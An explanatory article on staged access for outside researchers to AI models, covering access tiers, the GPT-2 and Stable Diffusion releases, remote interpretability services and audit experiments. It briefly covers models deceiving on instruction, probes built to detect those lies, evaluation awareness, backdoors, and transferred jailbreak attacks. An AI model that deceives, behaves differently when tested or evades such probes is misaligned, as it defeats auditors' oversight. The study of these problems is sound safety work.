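# Staged access for outside researchers: opening an AI model more deeply as safety evidence accumulates

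## What staged access is and where the idea came from

Staged access gives outside researchers deeper access to an AI model in steps, each of which depends on evidence that the model is safe enough to open that far. At first, researchers may only send the model questions and read its answers. Later, they may be allowed to retrain it or watch its internal workings as it runs, and in the final stage to take away a complete copy. Each set of permissions is called an access tier. The decision to move a group of researchers up a tier, based on stated criteria, is called a gate.

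A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. How it does this depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model without the developer's involvement. As the model processes text, each layer also produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers study these to learn how the model reached an answer, since the answer itself often doesn't show this. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, sometimes including its safeguards.

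Most users reach a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, because the user sees only what goes in and what comes out. Grey-box access opens some of the model's internals to the user, and white-box access lets the user inspect and change all of them.

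Staged access involves four parties. The developer trains the model and usually controls who can access it. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model, often before release. A vetted researcher is an outside scientist whom the developer has admitted after checking their identity, purpose and security, and who may be studying something other than the next release. The public includes everyone the developer has not checked.

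### Depth, breadth and timing

People use the word "release" to mean how deep access goes, how many people have it, or when they get it. A chat website may have a hundred million users who can't see the model's activations, while one laboratory with a copy of the weights has full access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, has separate entries for deepening access and for widening it. The entry on "staged release of model weights" describes a developer first offering the model through an API, looking for harmful features, and publishing the weights only if confident that the systemic risk is minimal. The entry on gradual release describes starting with a few selected customers of a hosted model and adding more, without changing what each of them can do.

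How long developers wait before publishing a model's weights varies widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening a hosted version. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced. A longer delay improves safety only if somebody uses it to learn about the model or prepare defences.

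Permission to use a model can also be of little use without the means to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which is what a developer makes available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to use it. For example, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so many people who are free to download it cannot run it.

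Staged access means giving outside researchers deeper access to an AI model as evidence of its safety accumulates. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described the simplest version, in which a developer publishes the research papers and architecture first, then opens an API, and releases the weights last, when people understand the model's safety better. The description doesn't specify who has to understand the model's safety, or how well.

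### GPT-2, 2019

The standard precedent is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs at a time when that was new. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes. In February 2019 it published only the smallest, out of concern that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave OpenAI's own account of the nine months that followed. (A parameter, in the table, is one of the numbers that make up the weights.)

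| 2019 | Model published | Published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector of machine-written text, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, code for a better detector |

Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI treated each size as a trial for the next. Between stages, its staff watched public forums for signs of misuse, built detectors and tested the models for bias. Four outside groups also studied the models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the University of Oregon studied bias, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the models. The University of Texas at Austin studied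 how well statistical methods could detect the output of fine-tuned versions.

These partners received the model under a non-commercial contract, a secure interface for sampling from the larger versions, or both. Under the contract, partners could use the model only for purposes listed in advance. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. The contract heavily limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

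The Cornell results are most relevant to the last step, the November release of the largest model. When the researchers hand-picked the most readable samples, readers found the 355-million model's output credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for both larger models, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up selected samples automatically, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and found a smaller gap between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. The public already had the 774-million model by November, so the final release added rather little on this measure.

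The results on detection were more mixed. A simple classifier correctly distinguished human from machine text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest. But when the Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, the model picked up each ideology fairly quickly, and an existing detector missed most of its output. The same detector almost never flagged human writing, however, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from a single account would be suspicious.

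OpenAI found very little misuse of GPT-2 beyond discussion of it. Forum users talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but most lacked the skills to do it, and the discussion had tailed off by mid-May. This is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about state-backed groups, which do not plan in public forums. OpenAI itself judged those groups the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse.

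OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, citing minimal evidence of misuse, the useful things people had built with the smaller versions (such as writing aids and code completion) and what it had learned from partners. It also had a reason unrelated to the model's safety. Because it had already described GPT-2 and published the smaller versions, OpenAI concluded that motivated people could replicate the rest whatever it did. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible. OpenAI had warned that signs of misuse would affect its timing, but it also admitted that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been hard and that the field urgently needed principled frameworks for doing so. GPT-2 was therefore released in stages, but with hardly any conditions that had to be met before the next stage. *On the Societal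 Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) credits the episode mainly with drawing attention to the link between release and misuse.

OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by depth of access, which also makes the precedent easy to misread for anyone designing access tiers. At every public stage, anyone could download the full model. From February anyone could fine-tune the 124-million-parameter model, read its activations and pass it on, and OpenAI could not take it back. The public had only a file of sample outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model until OpenAI released it in full. The partner programme comes much closer to staged access, since it gave a few identified groups controlled use of the larger models, under conditions, before anyone else had them.

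### Stable Diffusion, 2022

The release plan for Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the start-up Stability AI and several collaborators, did deepen access in stages. It began with a hosted test, in which more than 10,000 testers made 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Researchers could then request the weights, an offer that one of the lead developers posted on 11 August 2022, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). The final planned step was to release the weights to the public.

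The plan held until the weights leaked, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts at 12 days after the hosted release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August and describes 4chan users making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. On 21 August, The Decoder still expected the official public release within days.

Neither account of the leak identifies who was responsible, but the dates suggest it was a researcher. By 11 August the developers were sending the file to researchers on request, whereas people who use a hosted model never have a copy. Solaiman warns that restricting who can download a model is unreliable because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see who forwards a file to whom. Meta's language model LLaMA also leaked soon after Meta let researchers who accepted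 a non-commercial licence download the weights.

The Stable Diffusion leak in effect brought a planned public release forward by a few days. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced two protections for the public version, a licence with ethical and legal conditions and a classifier that removes unwanted images. The leak came before both. But users could disable the classifier, as the trade site ActuIA points out, so a determined abuser would have lost little by waiting for the official copy. The same leak would matter far more if the model might never have been released to the public, because nobody can recall weights once copies are circulating.

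### Structured access and the gradient of release

OpenAI and Stability AI both eventually released their model files. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for withholding them. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model, normally on its own servers, and people use it through an interface that the developer controls. An early example in the paper is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API.

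Shevlane's argument relies on software being both information and a tool. People can read and copy a file of weights, but they can also run it on the right computer, and an owner can let others use the model while keeping its design private. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Withholding part of the information doesn't give the owner the same control, because no partial disclosure limits users to harmless uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could either get no text at all or find a substitute for the missing code online and have the full chatbot. Shevlane also counts GPT-2 as selective disclosure, since the smaller models were worse at everything, including good uses, and came with no control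 over how users modified them.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through vetting, monitoring, rate limits or the model's design. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model, for example through fine-tuning, or by rebuilding it.

Shevlane thought this could still accommodate the researchers who most need to see inside a model, and suggested two arrangements. A researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. Or the interface could give approved researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone reproduce the model. Shevlane left open whether that access could safely extend to single neurons or only to the activations of whole layers.

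One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer, who may have commercial reasons for refusing access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum of access for outside researchers, and that open release does not share power in the relevant sense either, because users can do as they like but have no say over what others do. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on somebody building the institutions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes structured access as still a decision that developers make about their own interfaces, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers.

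Solaiman supplied the other common reference point, a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more thoroughly, but the developer has a harder time controlling the risks. Developers can separately choose whether to give everyone or only selected users access to a hosted model, an API or a download.

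Solaiman's gradient has two problems as a scale of depth. The "gradual or staged" level describes timing, yet it sits between fully closed and hosted as if it were a shallow kind of access, and Solaiman places GPT-2 there even though every stage of that release was a download. The API level is too broad. It covers both interfaces that only answer queries and interfaces that allow fine-tuning, and most of the tiers a developer might offer a vetted researcher fall within it.

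A scale of this kind also doesn't include a rule for when to move along it. The natural rule is to deepen access as evidence of safety accumulates, but much of that evidence can only come from people who already have deeper access, so a developer who waits for it before opening the next tier may be holding up the research that would produce it. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get black-box access and days rather than weeks to work, and that under these limits they can miss dangerous capabilities that deeper access would expose.

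## Defining the tiers: what a researcher can see and do at each depth

"API access" can mean many things, so the definition of each tier needs to state exactly what the researcher may send and what they get back. Six tiers cover most of what researchers ask for.

| Tier | What the researcher sends | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Prompts | Text |
| Reduced safeguards | Prompts, plus a choice of model version and filters | Text, including the raw chain of thought |
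| Probabilities | Prompts and sampling settings | Text, plus the probability of each possible next word |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | Use of a retrained model on the developer's servers |
| Internals | Code that reads or changes activations and gradients | The values the researcher asked for |
| Weights | Nothing | The model itself |

Querying a model is black-box access, with or without reduced safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class access to probabilities and basic fine-tuning as grey-box. Access to internals can be grey-box or white-box, depending on how far it goes, even when the weights stay on the developer's servers.

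### Queries, with and without safeguards

At the query tier, a researcher's program sends prompts, often thousands, and stores the answers. This is enough for much useful work. For example, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of nominally the same model. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

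A researcher who sends ordinary queries is testing a whole product, which may include hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters and web search as well as the model. Suppose the researcher asks how to make a toxin and gets a refusal. The model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but the researcher often can't tell from the refusal which one is correct.

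The reduced-safeguards tier helps researchers tell these explanations apart. The developer provides a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones, and lets the researcher switch the filters off. The developer also shares the raw chain of thought, the unsummarised reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Reading this can reveal that a model understood a task and chose not to do it. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cybersecurity tests use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, and that the results don't show how its public products ordinarily behave.

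METR, which tests what advanced models can do, had this kind of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided API access to both the final model and a version it called "railfree", along with the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public account. The two organisations still exchanged only text, which makes this tier much easier to provide than the deeper ones.

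### Probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it calculates a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token, while higher temperatures make the others more likely to be picked. Researchers at the probability tier can see the probabilities, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities"), and can set the temperature or choose a different rule for picking tokens.

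This is most useful for studying answers that a model rarely gives. If a model produces a particular harmful sentence once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher with ordinary queries needs about 10,000 samples to expect to see it once. A researcher who can look up probabilities can calculate the figure from a single request, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. (The same harmful content could appear in many other wordings, so this doesn't remove the need for sampling.)

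Access to probabilities also lets researchers run tests that don't work well as questions. Michaelov and colleagues describe one in which a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers compare the probability of "leaves", which is odd but possible, with that of "water", which is impossible. The model might not rank either word first, but the comparison shows whether its predictions reflect what is physically possible. Asking the model which ending makes more sense would also test its ability to answer questions, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

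This works only if the interface can score words that the researcher supplies. Probabilities for only the words the model chose would not help with the leaves and the water. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that had offered such scores since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn. A developer defining this tier should therefore specify which probabilities the interface will return.

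### Fine-tuning

At the fine-tuning tier, the researcher uploads examples, typically prompts paired with the desired answers. The developer trains a copy of the model on them on its own servers, and the researcher can query that copy but can't see its weights. The Middlebury study fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, which a fine-tuning service that rejects harmful examples would block today. Charnock and colleagues therefore say evaluators should get "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

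Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model does not normally show, so it gives evaluators a better estimate of the most someone could get the model to do.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for outputs that score well. In the third kind, the researcher writes a custom loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise), for instance to penalise a particular behaviour. Developers who provide any of these also need to explain how their training procedure works. Otherwise, if two models respond differently to the same data, a researcher can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the procedure.

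### Internals, through a remote interface

Researchers with access to a model's internals can read its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way to interpret them, called the logit lens. It takes activations from an early or middle layer and applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final layer's activations into scores for words. The resulting scores show which words are favored partway through the model's computation. For example, "cat" might score highly several layers before it appears in the output.

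Other methods change the activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into the same place in a run on another prompt. If the second answer changes to match the first, that part of the model probably carries information that the answer depends on. Researchers may also want gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect a chosen measure of the output.

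All of this depends on hooks, which are pieces of code that run at a chosen point in the model's computation and can record or replace the current values. Hooks are routine when the model is on the researcher's own computer. When it is on someone else's, either the values have to be sent to the researcher or the researcher's code has to run where the model is. Running the code there is usually faster, because activations from a large model take up a lot of space.

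The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service developed at Northeastern University, works this way. Researchers write their experiments using its free Python library, nnsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher enters "The truth is the" and sets three neurons (individual activations) in a middle layer to 10. The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

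1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which describes its layers but doesn't contain the weights.
2. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary Python. Instead of running it, nnsight records it as an "intervention graph", which lists the values to read from the model, the calculations to do with them and the places to put the results. The graph can't contain loops, so no step can depend on its own outcome.
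3. The library sends the graph to NDIF, whose servers already have the model loaded. They run the prompt and carry out the researcher's operations in between the model's own.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving, in this case the model's output scores.

Many researchers can share one loaded model, because their experiments use only a known set of operations and cannot permanently change the model. Anthropic's in-house tool Garçon lets users run any code, which makes sharing unsafe. Each user therefore needs a separate copy of the model, and this is expensive when the model is very large.

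NDIF's main limitation is that it has no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach, but researchers could legally download and run NDIF's current models themselves if they had the hardware. NDIF has shown that people can do serious interpretability work without holding the weights, but it hasn't tested whether such an interface can protect weights that someone wants to steal.

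In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed protecting closed models by capping how much data leaves the servers. With a low enough cap, copying a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years, and a watchful host would notice. The cap would hardly affect most researchers, because they can run their calculations on the server and download a small result.

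A cap on downloads would still affect some researchers, judging by a European pilot of the same technology. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 interpretability researchers remote access to models of up to 70 billion parameters. Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods, and about half of the users estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, although few gave feedback. Users also complained of interruptions and of waiting up to 30 minutes to download activations. The service had no built-in support for dictionary learning, which trains a second model on large numbers of activations to break them down into recognisable features. A host that caps downloads would need to let researchers do dictionary learning on its own machines.

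Hiding a model's design may be harder than hiding its weights. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that any interface to the internals would reveal the number and size of the model's components. nnsight does reveal this, since the user starts by downloading an outline of the components. A developer that considers its architecture a trade secret would have to build a more restrictive interface or rely on a confidentiality agreement.

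With remote access, the host also decides which models are available, who can use them, and which operations to permit. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its publicly funded computers are open only to researchers and educators with an American affiliation or collaborator. Experiments written in nnsight can update weights or run a training loop, so a closed developer adopting it would have to decide whether access to internals includes fine-tuning.

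### A copy of the weights

A researcher who receives the weights no longer needs the developer's servers, so the version can't change without warning and the researcher can combine methods freely. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a study that benefits from this kind of access. The study used activation patching and other methods to establish facts about what was happening inside various target models, then fine-tuned models to state those facts in words. A model trained to explain itself did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Running this study on a developer's servers would require access to internals, fine-tuning on the same models, and a way to use the results of the first in the second.

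The developer also can no longer control what people use the model for. With a hosted model, the provider decides which uses to allow and can exclude legitimate ones. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in. The team switched from commercial APIs to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to read the company's own logs.

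Access to the weights doesn't give a researcher everything available at the shallower tiers. A commercial product's filters are often separate programs, so someone with only the weights can't test whether those filters work. They also don't get the training data, earlier versions of the model or the system prompt. A researcher studying how well a deployed product resists misuse may be better off being able to turn its filters on and off than having the weights.

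### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time to work as separate dimensions of access. Evaluators need information about the model to interpret results. For example, if a model fails a test of a dangerous capability, they need to see the system prompt to check whether it included an instruction not to help. The time available affects which tests they can run. With three weeks or less, they mostly use existing tests and simple prompting, because they can't design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong.

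Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3) combine the three dimensions. Each level includes everything in the one before. In the table, "scaffolding" means the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Queries, versions from during training, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, switchable filters | Unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to filters |
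| Training data | Topics included and excluded, areas covered by fine-tuning, the model's intended behaviour | Nothing | Detailed contents, how the developer selected the data |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections, sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts, tests of the safeguards |
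| Safeguards | List of safeguards, filter design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but doesn't specify which kinds of model access to provide. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

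They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for step changes in capability or deployment decisions that depend on the evaluators' results. They think companies could provide AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Evaluators had also been given much less time than AL1 calls for. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of what the Code suggests. More time has a drawback for evaluators too, since the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what they tested.

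The dimensions can partly make up for each other. Log-probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, which helps a team with little time. But a detailed account of the training data won't help a team much if it has no time to read it. Information also can't fully replace access to the model. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, may be very hard to find from queries alone, even with the full training dataset.

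"Grey-box" access in the paper's general scheme includes reading some activations, but AL2, the grey-box level, doesn't. AL2 is also supposed to offer "substantial" information, but it gives researchers no more information about training data than AL1 does. Because these labels can mislead, a developer who promises "AL2" or "grey-box access" should attach the list of permissions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a whole company justifies rather than how deeply a model is opened. Auditors might see model internals, governance records and how the company allocates computing power, and they might interview staff. A company could give an auditor much of this access without opening the model very far. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier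 AI*, the British defence think tank RUSI recommends a shared vocabulary for access tiers, which would help readers distinguish the two kinds of level.

### What different researchers need

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers published from 2020 to early 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers use. Needs varied a lot by field, so researchers do not necessarily start at the top of the six-tier table and want to move down it.

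Evaluation research, which measures what models can do and how safely they behave, mostly needed queries, ideally with some fine-tuning. It accounted for five of the six papers that relied entirely on an API. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, depended much more on fine-tuning, which almost three quarters of its papers used. Work on robustness, meaning how models cope with unusual or hostile inputs, needed fine-tuning and gradients, though the sample had only seven such papers. Interpretability researchers needed to read and change both activations and weights, and one said that for now "you'd need everything".

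The paper counts probably understate the access outsiders need. Bucknall and Trager began their search with publications from AI companies and a few other labs, and 32 of the 66 papers studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built. Only one of the 18 purely academic papers did so. Projects abandoned for lack of access would not appear in the sample, and seven interviewees, all with academic positions, said that access had affected which projects they pursued. The survey is also more than three years old, and interpretability researchers then worked mostly on very small models, so they had less reason to ask for the internals of the largest ones.

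Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one cited case, a researcher had attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, but the model hadn't had that training. Bucknall and Trager recommend a dedicated research API with better model information, stable versions, probabilities and fine-tuning. They also want it to offer families of models that differ only in size or amount of fine-tuning, so that researchers can isolate the effect of one factor.

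Michaelov and colleagues argue that the access a researcher needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. A closed model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to generate a solution that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. It does not support reliable claims about future behavior, because the provider may change the model, or about the language model itself, because other parts of the product may be responsible for what the product does. Studying the model's internal mechanism requires open weights, and sometimes the training data or code.

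This is a strong case against drawing scientific conclusions from ordinary chat products, but it applies less to controlled access for researchers. The paper mainly compares a chat-style product with a full download and leaves out most of the tiers in between. A developer could address several of its objections without giving much deeper access, by keeping old versions available, letting researchers query the model without the surrounding software, and returning full probabilities. These changes would make even the query tier much more useful for research, because others could check the results.

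Beyond the probability tier, the kinds of access no longer form a natural sequence. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest needs fine-tuning, and can measure the outcome from the model's answers. An interpretability researcher who wants to know how the model represents a false statement needs activations and may never retrain it. Neither kind of access includes the other or is a natural trial run for it. Under the AL1 to AL3 scheme, the alignment researcher would get most of what they need at AL2, but the interpretability researcher would have to wait for AL3, which also brings custom fine-tuning and a large amount of confidential information.

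Fine-tuning and access to internals make more sense as separate branches, each with its own gate, with both granted only for projects that combine them. Developers can divide access to internals further. A researcher can switch off part of a model and observe the effect without seeing the original values. A researcher can also train a probe, a small program that detects a feature such as dishonesty from a model's activations, on the host's servers and receive only its results.

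## Estimating what a deeper tier adds to research

A deeper tier is worth its risk only if it lets researchers find things they would otherwise miss. How much more they find depends heavily on the research question, and sometimes they could learn as much with their current access by sending more queries or taking more time.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the general case for deeper access. Queries can show that a failure exists, but a model has too many possible inputs for queries to show that none does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. With queries, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering, but with access to activations, they could check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier could tell conservative users from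 liberal ones by the activations, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way than finding no pandering in the examples.

Casper and colleagues also point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. This example suggests that gradients help researchers find attacks, but also that they can sometimes do so without the gradients of the model they are attacking. The paper mainly surveys which techniques each kind of access makes possible, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much deeper access would improve an audit.

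*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Its best argument is that queries test the actual system, so the results reflect how it would behave in practice. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens this argument, but queries are still the most direct way to find out what users will get.

### Trading access for data and computing power

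Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what access adds. A probe, here a small neural network, plays the auditor. The experimenters train it to answer one question about a target model and then test it on new cases. They vary three resources:

- Access (*ℓ*) starts with the model's output alone. The next level adds the raw score or log-probabilities behind the output, and further levels add the activations of hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.
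- Data (*n*) is the number of queries or transcripts available to the probe.
- Computing power (*p*) is the number of parameters in the probe.

For each combination, they record *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), the best score any of their probe designs achieved. Combinations with the same score lie on a level curve. If one curve includes both deep access with little data and shallow access with a lot of data, an auditor can substitute more data for deeper access, or the reverse. A better probe design might score higher with the same resources, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

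The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data about two groups. Each classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, and the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of "yes":

$$\Delta = \left|\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{group 1}) - \Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{group 2})\right|$$

The probe estimated this gap from 4 to 100 queries. Deeper access reduced its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true gap, by only 0.01 to 0.03. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them.

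The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor asks for the model's response to one input, but the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input, for which the model gave the opposite answer. For example, an auditor might ask about a rejected loan applicant and receive the response for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. The probe has to judge whether the response belongs to the query.

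Goyal and colleagues scored this task with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An easy way to understand it is to pick one manipulated response and one honest response at random. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the manipulated one the higher suspicion score *s* (a tie counts as half):

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(\text{manipulated}) > s(\text{honest})\big)$$

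Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC alone can't be used to predict how many false alarms an auditor would face in practice, because that also depends on how common cheating is and how suspicious a response must be before the auditor acts.

With only the yes-or-no output, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or how much data it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing more, but the first layer added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe also had deeper access. An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating but has output-only access therefore can't compensate by asking for more queries.

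An auditor needs deeper access when the developer cheats more carefully. In the main experiment, the developer picked substitute inputs that the model was about equally confident about. Goyal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using the nearest input that had the opposite answer. The auditor could then detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone, because the model was unusually unsure about those inputs. A more determined developer could also try to fake the activations. The experiment didn't test this, but faking several consistent layers should be harder than changing one answer.

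### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a system prompt telling it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A user then asked it whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

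The table gives the average AUROC across the four models with the largest probe. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Averaged over all amounts of data, exposing the first hidden layer added about 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. On this task, a developer could provide most of the benefit of the internals tier by exposing a single layer.

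An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, and one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. But an auditor with both the 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer scored 0.98, and would rank about 2 in 100 pairs of replies wrongly instead of 8 or 10. The hidden layer helped much more when data was scarce, adding 0.20 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000.

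The auditor scored 0.90 with log-probabilities and 0.86 without them, so developers who have withdrawn log-probabilities from their interfaces have made this trade less favourable. Extra transcripts also cost more than the queries themselves, because someone has to determine which replies are lies.

The number of extra transcripts that one hidden layer could replace differed a lot between models. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98, compared with 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without one. On Mistral, the larger dataset gave the better result, 0.88 compared with 0.85. A developer can't assume that the right balance between transcripts and hidden layers on one model holds for another.

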